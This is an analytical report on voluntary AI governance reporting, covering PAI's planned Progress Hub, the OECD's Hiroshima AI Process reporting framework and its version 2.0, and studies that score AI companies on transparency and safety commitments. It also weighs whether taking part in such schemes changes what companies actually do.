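PAI's next plan relies more on what organisations report about themselves. On 6 July 2026, during the first United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Partnership on AI (2026) announced the Global AI Progress Hub and an annual report, "Global Responsible AI: Measures of Progress".

PAI has invited organisations from several sectors to describe their work within a common framework that also covers AI's effects on jobs, well-being and human connection. The Hub will also track actions that come out of international summits, which could help people check whether governments and companies keep their public promises. PAI plans to open the Hub to the public in spring 2027.

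Early contributors include BBC StoryWorks (the BBC's commercial content studio) and a series on AI run by New America, a US think tank. Neither develops foundation models. PAI says there are other contributors, but it has not said whether any large AI developer has agreed to take part. The Hub will have limited use for comparing large developers unless most of them contribute and answer the same questions.

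For the progress reports, PAI chose the companies and looked for evidence itself, so OpenAI was still counted in 2025 even though it did not reply. A company that prefers not to submit anything to the Hub, however, could be missing from it. PAI could address this by listing the organisations it invited, including those that declined. It could also keep reviewing the public documents of companies that stay out.

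According to the Partnership on AI's *Responsible AI Takes Shape* (2026), the annual report is meant to be an independent assessment of the actions in the Hub. PAI has not yet named the assessors or published their criteria, and says only that a multistakeholder community will guide the method. The contributors are PAI partners, and partners are also helping to fund the work, so "independent" needs a more precise definition. It could mean that PAI's staff write the report without the contributors' approval, as they did with the progress reports, or that someone outside PAI makes the judgements.

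PAI has also not said whether contributors must supply supporting documents, whether anyone will test a sample of their claims, what happens if a claim turns out to be false, or whether the report will rate organisations by name. The answers will determine whether the report measures more than disclosure. For example, if a company tells the Hub that it trained its staff to handle dangerous conversations, an assessor could ask for the training records and interview some of the staff. Finding out whether the training had helped users would require more evidence, such as results from the same test before and after the training.

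In its announcement, PAI says the two projects "establish a global standard" for assessing whether AI systems are ethical, safe and trustworthy. That is a large claim for a platform that outsiders cannot use yet. It also doesn't match PAI's design, which relies on organisations' accounts of their own actions rather than tests of AI systems. PAI's list of publications up to early October 2026 contains nothing from the Hub, so the first evidence of how it works will probably come when it opens.

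## How companies report on themselves under the Hiroshima framework

PAI's planned Progress Hub will resemble the Hiroshima framework, which the OECD already runs. Since the framework opened in February 2025, organisations have answered a questionnaire about how they manage the risks of advanced AI, and the OECD has published their answers in full. The first round of answers is hard to compare and even harder to check, although using the same questions for everyone should make comparison easier than it is for PAI's staff, who have to search through whatever each company has published.

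### The G7 code of conduct

G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in Japan in May 2023. That December, their digital ministers adopted a set of principles for everyone who develops or uses advanced AI, and a voluntary code of conduct aimed mainly at developers. Under the code, an organisation should take 11 actions:

1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life.
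2. Look for weaknesses, incidents and misuse after release, and deal with them.
3. Report publicly on what its systems can and cannot do, and on how people should use them.
4. Share information about risks and incidents with others.
5. Adopt and disclose policies for governing AI and managing its risks.
6. Invest in security.
7. Develop ways to identify AI-generated content.
8. Carry out research on reducing risks to safety, security and society.
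9. Give priority to AI that addresses the world's greatest challenges.
10. Help to develop and adopt international technical standards.
11. Protect personal data and intellectual property.

The actions in the Hiroshima code of conduct are so broad that almost any serious developer could claim to follow them. For example, a firm with two security engineers and a firm with 2,000 can both say they invest in security.

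*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study by the think tank Brookings and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, traces the monitoring scheme to the Trento Declaration of March 2024. In that declaration, G7 ministers pledged to monitor how organisations apply the code, with the OECD's support. The G7 has no permanent staff and its presidency changes every year, which is probably why it turned to the OECD. The monitoring covers only organisations that choose to apply the code, so a developer that ignores the code has nothing to report.

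Companies submit their reports to the OECD's staff, not to the Global Partnership's member governments, and the Global Partnership did not create the framework. It did name the framework as a priority in February 2026, and its membership helps determine who may take part. An organisation is eligible if its country belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership, or adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. Including Global Partnership members probably makes few more companies eligible, since any country that joins has to adhere to the recommendation anyway.

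The rule also excludes organisations from some countries that support the Hiroshima process. The process has a Friends Group of 57 countries and the EU, and Bogen and colleagues count 13 of these countries whose organisations cannot report, including Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates, though three of the 13 are EU members whose position is unclear. They recommend admitting organisations from all 13.

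The OECD tested a draft of the questionnaire between 9 July and 6 September 2024 with 20 organisations from ten countries. These included AI developers, start-ups, research institutions and firms that specialise in AI compliance and auditing, according to the Italian G7 presidency's summary, *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). After the pilot, the OECD was to compare the draft with existing reporting schemes to avoid duplication, build an online form, and propose a brand that participants could use.

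### Thirty-nine questions

The first version had seven sections, which the OECD matched to the code's actions in *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*.

| Section | Actions | Questions | An example of what the OECD asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | 1, 4, 6, 10 | 8 | How do you test whether a model is fit to leave development? |
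| Risk management and information security | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 | 8 | How do you protect unreleased model weights? |
| Transparency reporting | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 | 5 | Do you publish clear documents on capabilities and limitations? |
| Governance and incident management | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 | 8 | Do you report incidents publicly? |
| Content authentication | 7, 10 | 2 | How can users tell that they are dealing with AI? |
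| Research and investment | 1, 7, 8 | 4 | What research are you doing to reduce social and environmental risks? |
| Human and global interests | 9 | 4 | Do you support education about AI? |

Almost all the questions were open-ended, with no limit on the length of answers. Only one, on whether the organisation uses incident reports to identify risks, took a yes or no. The OECD estimated that the form would take three to four hours to complete, depending on how easily an organisation could gather the information.

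An organisation must attest that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that the organisation is eligible, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but they do not assess or verify the substance of its answers. The OECD then lists the organisation's name and logo under the Hiroshima brand, but warns readers that it is not endorsing the organisation's practices or certifying that the organisation follows the code.

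The OECD can remove an organisation that goes more than a year without completing the questionnaire. It can also remove one that has knowingly given inaccurate information or acted in a way that conflicts with its report. Removal could hurt a company that cares about its reputation. But the OECD does not check the substance of the reports, so someone else, such as a journalist or a former employee, would probably have to discover the inaccuracy or conflict first.

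### What OpenAI and Google wrote about incidents

Three questions in the fourth section concern incidents. OpenAI and Google both answered them in April 2025, each in its own *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025).

| Question | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Do you keep internal records of how you deal with reported incidents? | Yes: investigation logs, reviews of causes and corrective actions, and notes on lessons learned, which feed into audits | Yes: assessments after launch, "mature" incident management, and central repositories that track the history of models and data |
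| How do you tell others about vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse? | By contacting customers and partners, coordinating the disclosure of vulnerabilities, taking part in industry groups and occasionally publishing a post | Through the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement and other channels "as appropriate" |
| Do you report incidents publicly? | Yes, when appropriate, for incidents with a broader impact | Yes, on a company blog, with a link to an example, and on a status page for its cloud services |

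OpenAI answers the question about record-keeping more directly than Google, because it names documents that an auditor could ask to see. Google mostly describes how it responds to incidents. It may well keep the same kinds of logs as OpenAI, but readers cannot tell, because the OECD did not ask about particular records. Google gives slightly better evidence of public reporting, since anyone can open its example.

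Readers cannot tell from the answers which company handles incidents better. Neither company's answers define an incident or state how many it recorded, how long it took to deal with them or what share it made public. OpenAI writes that it logs "significant" incidents but doesn't explain what makes one significant.

Anthropic took a third approach in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). It answered all three questions by naming sections of the Transparency Hub on its website, adding only that it had signed the Frontier Model Forum's agreement. Anthropic may have published as much as the other two, but a reader has to find the right pages. Anthropic can also edit those pages later, so they may no longer show what it told the OECD in April 2025.

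The answers on testing include a few numbers. Before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside red-teamers who spoke 45 languages between them. These figures give some idea of OpenAI's effort but not of how many attacks succeeded, and OpenAI refers readers to a separate document for that. Google describes its internal red teams and public hacking events but does not give their size.

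When asked about standards and best practices, Google also cites its work with PAI, naming frameworks on deployment, synthetic media and data enrichment that it describes as jointly launched. The answer is accurate, but it shows that a company can cite its part in one voluntary programme when reporting to another without describing any change in its own conduct.

### The OECD's reading of 20 reports

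The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* (September 2025) analyses the first 20 reports, and its *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarises the results. The analysis found that firms that sell to consumers tend to publish model cards, while those that sell to other businesses disclose information mainly in contracts, which outsiders do not normally see. Large technology firms pay more attention to risks to society as a whole and use more advanced methods to evaluate them. Most participants tell users about AI through their policies and product design, but only some of the larger firms are trying out watermarks and similar tools. Participants work with universities and governments more than with civil society.

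All of this describes what 20 volunteers chose to report about themselves. The OECD sometimes goes further, finding that investment in AI safety is growing and incident management is expanding, and concluding that "transparency is becoming a norm, not an exception". A single round of reports cannot show growth unless participants described what they had done before, and even then the evidence is their own account. Twenty volunteers are also too few to establish a norm, especially since organisations that already had something good to report were probably more likely to take part.

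Several participants told the OECD that the exercise had unexpected benefits inside their organisations. They said it clarified who was responsible for what, improved communication between technical, legal and executive staff, and helped them compare themselves with their peers. *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, repeats the claim but is not independent confirmation, because it relies on the same OECD study and the ministry has been one of the main promoters of the Hiroshima process.

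The claim is plausible because the questions range from insider threats to environmental research, and few people could answer them all without talking to other departments. But the only evidence for it is what participants said. Nobody measured how well departments worked together before and after the reporting, and participants had a reason to justify the time they had spent.

### Why participants objected to ranking

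In a University of Tokyo working paper, *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) looked more closely at why companies took part. They approached all 19 organisations that had reported by the end of April 2025 and interviewed 11. Seven were Japanese, including SoftBank and NEC, and the other four were Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. Each company's interview lasted 30 to 45 minutes, usually with the person who had drafted the answers. Interviewees spoke anonymously and as individuals, but some shared a session with people from other companies, which may have made them less candid. All 11 companies were large by the classification that Bogen and colleagues use, so the interviews provide little evidence about the experience of small firms.

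Some interviewees wrote their reports to show international bodies or regulators that their company was responsible, while others wrote for business customers, the general public or their own staff. These different audiences help explain why the reports differ so much. A company writing for a client's engineers will include technical detail that a company writing for shareholders leaves out, even if both test their models the same way.

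Many interviewees found some of the questions unclear and did not know how much detail to give. They were unsure whether to describe a particular model or the whole company, and firms that both develop and use AI did not know which role to answer for. The amount of work varied. Several Japanese companies found it hard to coordinate their departments, while some interviewees had mainly rearranged information that was already public, which gave outsiders a convenient summary but little new information.

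In June 2025, most of the interviewees met Japanese officials, academics and staff from the Global Partnership's Tokyo centre. Ema and colleagues presented criteria for evaluating the reports and a sample ranking, and some participants objected strongly. The OECD heard similar objections, including that a ranking could place a company that admits a weakness below one that keeps quiet about it.

Ema and colleagues largely side with the participants. They argue that simple scores ignore differences between industries and cultures and could discourage companies from reporting. They also cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops working well once people make it their target. A company could raise its score by writing a fuller report without changing anything else. Ema and colleagues would rather use the reports to credit companies for being open, and leave audits to other schemes.

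The first reports were a poor basis for scores because the companies had answered the questions in such different ways. The prediction that ranking would drive companies away is less convincing, since it comes from the people whose reports would be ranked. Google mentions in its Hiroshima report that it submitted one of its Gemini models for scoring in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which publishes companies' names and scores. One interviewee also thought that recognition from investors would be a strong incentive to take part, but investors would have to judge which reports are better in order to reward the good ones.

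### What Brookings found in 24 reports

Bogen and colleagues collected evidence from non-participants as well as participants. They read the 24 reports submitted by late November 2025, received 110 responses to a survey of people who work on AI, and interviewed some people who had designed or used the framework. Among survey respondents who gave an affiliation, researchers were the largest group. The survey also reached policymakers, companies and public interest groups.

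Nine of the 24 organisations were Japanese and seven were American. None came from France, Italy or the United Kingdom, although all three belong to the G7. Eighteen were large, three were medium-sized and three had fewer than ten employees. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations that helped develop the questionnaire submitted a report. Ema and colleagues list Meta and Mistral AI as contributors, but neither is among the 24.

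The reports ranged from 9 pages to Microsoft's 60, and half were 17 pages or shorter. Length is a poor guide to what a reader will learn. The second longest report, at 43 pages, came from the Canadian company TELUS Digital, which marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems. Anthropic's report was 10 pages, shorter than the 14-page report from Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea.

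The organisations also differed in what they reported on. Thirteen described company-wide practices, ten combined these with information on particular models, and one focused more on its models. A third of the reports relied heavily on links to other documents. Some companies used links to add detail, but others used them in place of an answer. Bogen and colleagues observe that companies under intense public scrutiny may give less detail in the report itself because they can point to their existing system cards and policy documents.

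Most answers were general and hard to verify. Companies described red-teaming programmes but rarely gave error rates or test scores, which would help outsiders judge whether the programmes worked. They tended to say they had policies on privacy without explaining, for example, how they removed personal details from training data. Bogen and colleagues partly blame the questions, many of which asked whether an organisation does something rather than exactly what it does.

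Most organisations also failed to distinguish clearly between practices already in force and those they were planning or testing. This is perhaps the most serious weakness, because a customer may be able to work with a general description of a safeguard but needs to know whether it exists. The lack of clarity also makes a company's reports harder to compare over time, since a company that reports the same measure two years running may have introduced it in between.

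These findings are better supported than the claimed internal benefits, because anyone can open the reports and check for missing numbers or vague answers. The survey is weaker evidence because Bogen and colleagues recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, and so probably overrepresented people interested in AI governance. Even so, about half of the respondents knew of the framework but not its details.

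The researchers asked respondents who had submitted a report whether doing so had helped change their organisation's policies. They do not report how many said yes, which would have been the most useful result for judging the framework's effect. They also conclude that reporting can help a company clarify responsibilities and find gaps, but this again depends on what companies told them.

Google, Microsoft and Amazon all donate to Brookings, and one of the study's authors had moved to Amazon Web Services by the time the study appeared. Bogen and colleagues disclose both facts. Their tone is fairly gentle, and they describe the framework's value as "documented success", but their findings about vague and unverifiable answers are unflattering to these companies.

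Their recommendations include examples of good answers, separate guidance for different kinds of organisation, and some quantitative measures. They also want companies to state which parts of a report an outsider has audited, who the auditor was and what the audit found. Governments and large customers could give companies a reason to make this effort by taking good reports into account when they choose suppliers.

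### Version 2.0

The OECD launched a second version of the reporting framework on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. The OECD (2026) says it particularly wanted to attract small and medium-sized firms. The new form, *HIROSHIMA AI PROCESS VOLUNTARY REPORTING FRAMEWORK V2.0*, has 31 numbered questions. Many have boxes to tick, followed by a request for a written explanation.

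| Criticism of the first version | What version 2.0 changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Companies did not know which role to answer for | They identify themselves as model developers, application developers or deployers, and the OECD recommends questions for each | They can still mix several products in one answer |
| Answers were vague | Tick-lists name specific practices, and follow-up questions ask, for example, who has the authority to approve a release | Companies decide how fully to explain themselves |
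| Small firms found the form difficult | Many questions accept "not applicable", and firms can concentrate on those for their role | Many of the 31 questions have several parts |
| Technology was moving on | New questions cover AI agents, including limits on their actions and ways to interrupt them | Companies list their controls but need not show how well they work |
| Companies mixed plans with current practice | Any tools they list from the OECD's catalogue must be in current use, and they can state that they have no controls on agents | Most tick-lists have no separate box for planned measures |
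| Nobody checked the answers | Companies can report outside testing of their systems | They need not say whether anyone has audited the report |

Version 2.0 therefore deals best with the confusion that participants complained about, and least with the outside checking that Bogen and colleagues wanted.

Tick-boxes make it much quicker to see which companies claim to do something, but they don't show how often or how thoroughly the companies do it. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it "occasionally" shared information about incidents through public posts. The new form has a box for sharing information publicly, which a company could tick whether it published one post in a year or a full account of every serious incident. Only the written follow-up, on what type of information the company shares, might show the difference.

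The question about documentation has a similar problem. The OECD asks what information an organisation publishes "for any of your AI products", so a company with one well-documented model and ten undocumented ones can tick every box. PAI's 2025 ratings had a similar weakness.

Some of the boxes do not describe safeguards. Under measures that promote lawful use of data, for example, a company can tick that its AI training is "a non-consumptive use of any underlying data". This is closer to a legal argument that developers make in copyright disputes than to a protection for authors, but a reader who counted ticks would credit the company for it.

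Other additions are more informative. The OECD now asks whether a company publishes statistics on how people use its AI, a practice PAI found to be rare in 2025. But the question concerns adoption and economic effects, so a company can answer yes without publishing anything about misuse. The OECD also invites organisations to estimate the staff time and money they spend on compliance. If enough of them do, it will have a better basis for judging the burden on small firms than its original estimate of three to four hours.

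The new form keeps the seven sections but changes many of the questions, which makes it harder to follow a company from the first round to the second. For example, the OECD used to ask how companies reduced harmful bias in their data, and now asks about data quality and fairness. If an answer improves between 2025 and 2026, readers will have to work out whether the company changed its practice or only received a clearer question. Bogen and colleagues had suggested a stable core of questions, with other parts that the OECD could update. Keeping the 2026 questions largely unchanged for a few years would now help comparison more than another redesign.

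### A participant's view, and the reports so far

Salesforce, which sells business software and AI agents, submitted a 34-page report in the first round and helped with the second version. Paula Goldman, its chief ethical and humane use officer, makes the business case for reporting in *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, a July 2026 post on the OECD's site. Goldman argues that countries are adopting different rules and definitions of risk, and that companies need a common language for explaining how they govern AI. Goldman thinks this matters more now that agents make purchases and decisions and several companies may share responsibility for a single system.

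A shared format could save a company like Salesforce from answering the same question differently for each customer and government. But transparency becomes a competitive advantage only if customers read the reports and choose suppliers partly on that basis, and Bogen and colleagues found that the organisations that deploy AI were largely unfamiliar with the framework. Salesforce was also one of the 11 companies that Ema and colleagues interviewed, so its post adds detail to the participants' case but is not an additional independent source.

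Twenty-five organisations had published reports by 4 May 2026, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a civil society group that supports the process. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* gives the same number for the first round. It says the OECD's 2025 paper analysed all 25 reports, but that paper covers only 20.

When version 2.0 opened, more than 50 organisations had pledged to use it. At least 14 of them had reported under the first version, including Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI. Mistral AI, which had helped develop the first questionnaire but had not submitted a report, also pledged. Many of the other newcomers were French, such as the transport operator RATP and the consultancy Capgemini, which fits with the launch in Paris under France's G7 presidency. Google, Anthropic and Meta had not pledged, but organisations can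 submit a report without pledging.

The OECD invited organisations that wanted to be in its next review to report by 1 September 2026. It has since begun to publish its findings in a series of posts. The first, *Inside AI risk management*, introduces the results on managing risk, and the second, *Governing agentic AI*, published in December, covers how organisations govern AI agents. A pledge to report is a small voluntary commitment that is unusually easy to check, because the OECD has published the names of those who made it and publishes every report it receives.

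## Does taking part change what AI companies do?

DeepMind's rules for data workers suggest that guidance can change one company's conduct, and participants in the Hiroshima framework say that reporting helped them internally. A few cases and testimonials can't show what usually happens, so the wider argument for taking part depends on studies that score many companies against the same criteria. It goes like this:

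1. Companies that take part in voluntary programmes score better than companies that don't.
2. The scores reflect what the companies actually do.
3. Nothing else explains the gap, such as which companies choose to join, how large they are, when they joined or what the law requires of them.
4. So taking part improves company practice.

Higher scores among participants are weak evidence that taking part changes what companies do. Whether participants score higher depends on which criteria are used. The scores also reflect public documents more than practice, and the companies that join differ from the rest in ways that would affect their scores even if they had not joined.

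### Sixteen companies and the White House

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights and reporting models' limitations. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. A company got a point if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 showed it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored each company independently and agreed on 76% of the 480 judgements, and the team settled the rest by discussion.

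The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83% (25 of 30 points), and Apple scored lowest, with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores.

| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum members | 6 | 74.4% |
| Other signatories | 10 | 40.7% |
| Signed in July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% |
| Signed in September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% |
| Signed in July 2024 (Apple) | 1 | 13.3% |

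Forum members scored much higher than the other companies. But all 16 companies had signed the commitments, so the scores can't show whether signing made any difference.

Forum membership also overlaps almost completely with signing early. Six of the seven companies that signed in July 2023 belonged to the Forum by the end of 2024. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, close to the average for non-members. This is weak evidence, from only one company, that high scores are associated more with membership, or with whatever leads companies to join, than with signing early.

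The companies did worst on securing model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 got no points. They averaged 92% on marking AI-generated audio and images, partly because companies that don't make audio or image models got the points automatically. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which it would want to advertise anyway. None got the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

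### Two other scorecards

Forum members do much less well in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores 13 companies on 100 indicators. The five members it covers scored between 31 and 46. Their average was 38, slightly below the average of 42 for the other eight companies.

The two results are compatible because the lists cover different subjects. The White House commitments are mostly about safety testing, security and reporting, which are the subjects the Forum works on. The Transparency Index also asks about training data, computing power and cost, and large developers guard this information closely. Google, for example, told the Index's researchers that it endorses the Forum's method for measuring the computing power used in training but won't disclose the figure. The researchers suspect that major companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little reason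 to aim for a high one.

Forum members' disclosures don't consistently match, though one might expect them to if the Forum shaped what its members disclose. Anthropic and OpenAI got the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators, but Meta matched each of the other members on fewer than 70. Midjourney and Mistral, which don't belong to the Forum, matched each other on 86. The researchers know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates its members' disclosures.

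The newest scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to 3 June 2026. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using documents, press reports, model tests and a survey that five of the companies answered.

| Company | Score (out of 4.3) | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C |
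| Meta | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− |
| xAI | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F |

The top four all belonged to the Forum in mid-2025, and the other five did not. So Forum members tend to score better than other companies on safety, but not on transparency in general. Even on safety, the highest grade among them is only a C+.

Mistral's case is some evidence against a link between taking part and good practice. The company signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in full and helped develop the first Hiroshima questionnaire, yet it came last.

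### PAI partners, with and without IBM

Neither PAI nor the Transparency Index's researchers have published a comparison of PAI partners with other firms. The comparison below is a simple calculation from the Index's 2025 scores and the partner list in the Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026). The Index's text gives two scores each for Anthropic and Meta, and the table uses the pair, one score per company, that fits the Index's published average.

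| PAI partners | Score | Other firms | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Writer | 72 |
| Google | 41 | AI21 Labs | 66 |
| Amazon | 39 | Anthropic | 46 |
| OpenAI | 35 | DeepSeek | 32 |
| Meta | 31 | Alibaba | 26 |
| | | Mistral | 18 |
| | | Midjourney | 14 |
| | | xAI | 14 |
| **Average** | **48.2** | **Average** | **36.0** |
| **Average without IBM** | **36.5** | **Average** | **36.0** |

PAI partners score 12 points higher on average than the other companies, but only half a point higher if IBM is excluded. Writer and AI21 Labs, like IBM, sell mainly to other businesses. If they are excluded too, the other companies' average falls to 25.0 and PAI partners are again more than 11 points ahead. With only 13 companies, the result depends on which ones are excluded.

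Even if the gap were steadier, the calculation couldn't show that partnership caused it. Four of the five partners helped found PAI before the Index existed, so they have no scores from before they joined. IBM also has a more obvious reason than its partnership to be open. It sells AI to businesses, which take on some of the risk of any model they build into a product and want to know what is in it. The four companies in the Index that sell mainly to businesses average 68, against 30 for the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. This gap is about three times as large as the one between PAI partners and other firms.

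Changes over time are a little more informative than a single year's scores. The Index's researchers have scored six companies in all three editions, four of them PAI partners. Between 2023 and 2025, Amazon gained 27 points and Google 1, while OpenAI lost 13 and Meta 23, so the partners' scores fell by 2 points on average. Outside PAI, AI21 Labs gained 41 points and Anthropic 10. PAI partners did worse on these figures, but two companies make a very small comparison group, and the researchers changed most of the questions in 2025.

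The White House scores are also weak evidence that joining PAI changes what companies do. PAI partners scored well overall because they include five of the six Forum members. But among the ten signatories outside the Forum, the three PAI partners (Adobe, Apple and IBM) scored no better on average than the other seven.

### What the scores measure

Like PAI's ratings, most of these scores measure disclosure better than conduct. This is clearest for security, where Wang and colleagues found that 11 of 16 companies had published nothing that earned a point for protecting model weights. A year later, 8 of the 13 companies in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* had disclosed the measures they use, partly because its researchers asked them to. Some of those companies had probably been protecting their weights all along, so a score of zero did not necessarily mean poor security.

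A company's score also depends on how much effort it puts into dealing with the scorers. After companies received their first scores from the Transparency Index, they corrected and clarified their answers, which raised the average by almost 10 points. A company with enough staff to do this well will score higher than one with the same practices and no time to reply.

The opposite error also happens when a company earns points without much evidence of good practice. Meta got the point for the White House commitment to protect children because it partnered with two child protection groups. Wang and colleagues gave it the point even though encryption on Meta's platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child sexual exploitation. They credited any constructive step because the commitment was too vague to judge a company's conduct as a whole.

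A more basic problem is that some scorecards give points for taking part. One of Wang and colleagues' 30 indicators is whether a company belongs to a forum that shares information about risks, and they awarded it largely for membership of the Frontier Model Forum. This one indicator explains only about 3 points of a 34-point gap. The problem is bigger in the Future of Life Institute's scorecard, where five of the ten indicators on information sharing concern voluntary cooperation, including whether a company reported under the Hiroshima framework, signed the EU code and answered the Institute's own survey. It is reasonable to credit companies for these things, but doing so makes the grade unsuitable for testing whether companies that cooperate also behave better.

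The Institute's experts looked at conduct as well as promises, and judged that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba had records on whistleblowers that didn't match their policies. They noted, for example, that Meta's policy was reasonable on paper but that the company was actively enforcing an agreement that barred someone from criticising it. These findings are direct evidence that a company's conduct can differ from its written policy, including at Forum members and PAI partners.

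Even so, the Future of Life Institute says that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are true. It also campaigns for stricter control of AI, and several of its experts have publicly called for the same, so its grading may be harsher than most. That would lower every company's grade but wouldn't obviously change their ranking.

### Who joins, how big they are and when

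The EU's code of practice provides an unusually clear example of a selection effect. Companies that signed the code scored 11.2 points higher in the 2025 Transparency Index than companies that hadn't. The code came out midway through the Index's work, after the companies' reports were due, and the Index's researchers believe it had not yet affected how much companies disclosed. One of them also helped to write the code, so he had no obvious motive to play down its effect. If they are right, nearly all of that gap reflects which kinds of company signed. A researcher who didn't know the dates could easily have credited the code with making companies more open.

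This gap is about as large as the one between PAI partners and other firms, and IBM accounts for much of it too. Without IBM, the signatories' lead falls to about 4 points.

The Index contains another measure of selection. In 2025, seven companies wrote their own reports for the researchers, and they scored about twice as high on average as the six whose reports the researchers prepared. Much of this gap exists because a company can reveal things that nobody else could find. So the researchers also compared the two groups on six indicators that a company can only meet by publishing something anyone can find, such as a change log or the model's weights. The companies that wrote their own reports still did better, with 4.6 points against 3.5. Writing the report can't explain that part of their lead, so they seem to have been more open to begin with.

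The Frontier Model Forum selects its members by setting conditions for joining, though it may also have helped them. It has published technical reports on how to put safety frameworks into practice, and Wang and colleagues point out that these were partly meant to help companies meet voluntary commitments. But they think the early signatories probably scored better because their business practices already fitted the commitments.

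Size explains less of the Forum members' higher scores than it seems to. They can afford teams to write policies, but so can Apple, Nvidia, IBM and Salesforce, which all scored below every Forum member on the White House commitments. A company's type of business probably matters more than its wealth. The commitments suit firms that train the most advanced models and sell access to them. Wang and colleagues doubt that a duty to protect model weights was appropriate for signatories that mostly build products on other companies' models.

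Timing is harder to rule out. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023, the month they signed the White House commitments, and their scores averaged 78%. Amazon and Meta, which joined in May 2024, both scored 67%. Longer membership may do more good, but it is equally possible that the companies keenest on safety founded the Forum, or that the founders started writing the relevant documents earlier. The scores fit all three explanations because Wang and colleagues measured each company only once.

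### What happened when researchers asked

The early editions of the Transparency Index come closest to a before-and-after test. In 2023, its researchers scored ten companies by searching for public information, and the average score was 37 out of 100. For the 2024 edition, they kept the same 100 indicators but asked 19 companies for reports, and published reports from the 14 that agreed. The companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, and the average score rose to 58.

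This evidence is much better than a comparison of members with non-members. The researchers know what was public before, what was public afterwards and how it became public. Every company they scored in both years disclosed something new, and some set up internal processes to produce the reports. The change took about seven months, which leaves little time for other causes. Asking companies precise questions and publishing the answers under their names probably got them to disclose more.

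However, this result applies only to taking part in the Index, not to membership of PAI or the Forum, neither of which asks its members for anything so specific. Some of the new information was also fairly trivial. For example, several companies earned points on the treatment of data workers by explaining that they didn't use any. A company can also reveal how many chips it used to train a model without changing how it trains the next one. The five companies that declined could have served as a comparison group if the researchers had searched for their public information at both dates, but the 2024 edition covered only companies that sent reports.

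In 2025, the average score fell to just under 41, reversing the earlier improvement. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the share of companies agreeing to write a report fell from 74% to 30%. One company that declined said it didn't consider itself an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

Part of the fall comes from harder questions in the new edition. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers deliberately made some of the others stricter. For example, a company used to get a point for saying that its model could generate text, but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. Four companies were also new to the Index, and all scored below average.

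But some of the decline is real. Of the nine companies scored in both years, seven scored lower, and several withheld facts that they had disclosed before. OpenAI named Microsoft as its source of computing power in 2024 but named no source in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data and the energy used in training. Meta, which fell from 60 points to 31, published no technical report for its Llama 4 model. The other two companies scored higher, IBM by 31 points and Writer by 16.

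Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by four of the Index's researchers, concludes that these differences mainly reflect how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency. Being ranked evidently pushed some companies to be more transparent in some years. It did not stop Meta and OpenAI from falling from first and second place in 2023 to the bottom two places by 2025 among the six companies scored in every edition.

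The summary also mentions that Google was late in publishing a model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5. British lawmakers criticised the delay because Google had publicly committed to releasing such documents, and their complaint would have been weaker without that commitment. The effect is modest, but it is one way a promise without penalties could still influence a company.

### Safety frameworks, Seoul and the law

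At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would evaluate and manage severe risks from their models. This promise is easier to check than most because anyone can see whether a company has published a framework. The nonprofit SaferAI has scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, so at least 12 companies have published one. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, how it decides which risks are too high, what it does to reduce them, and who is responsible.

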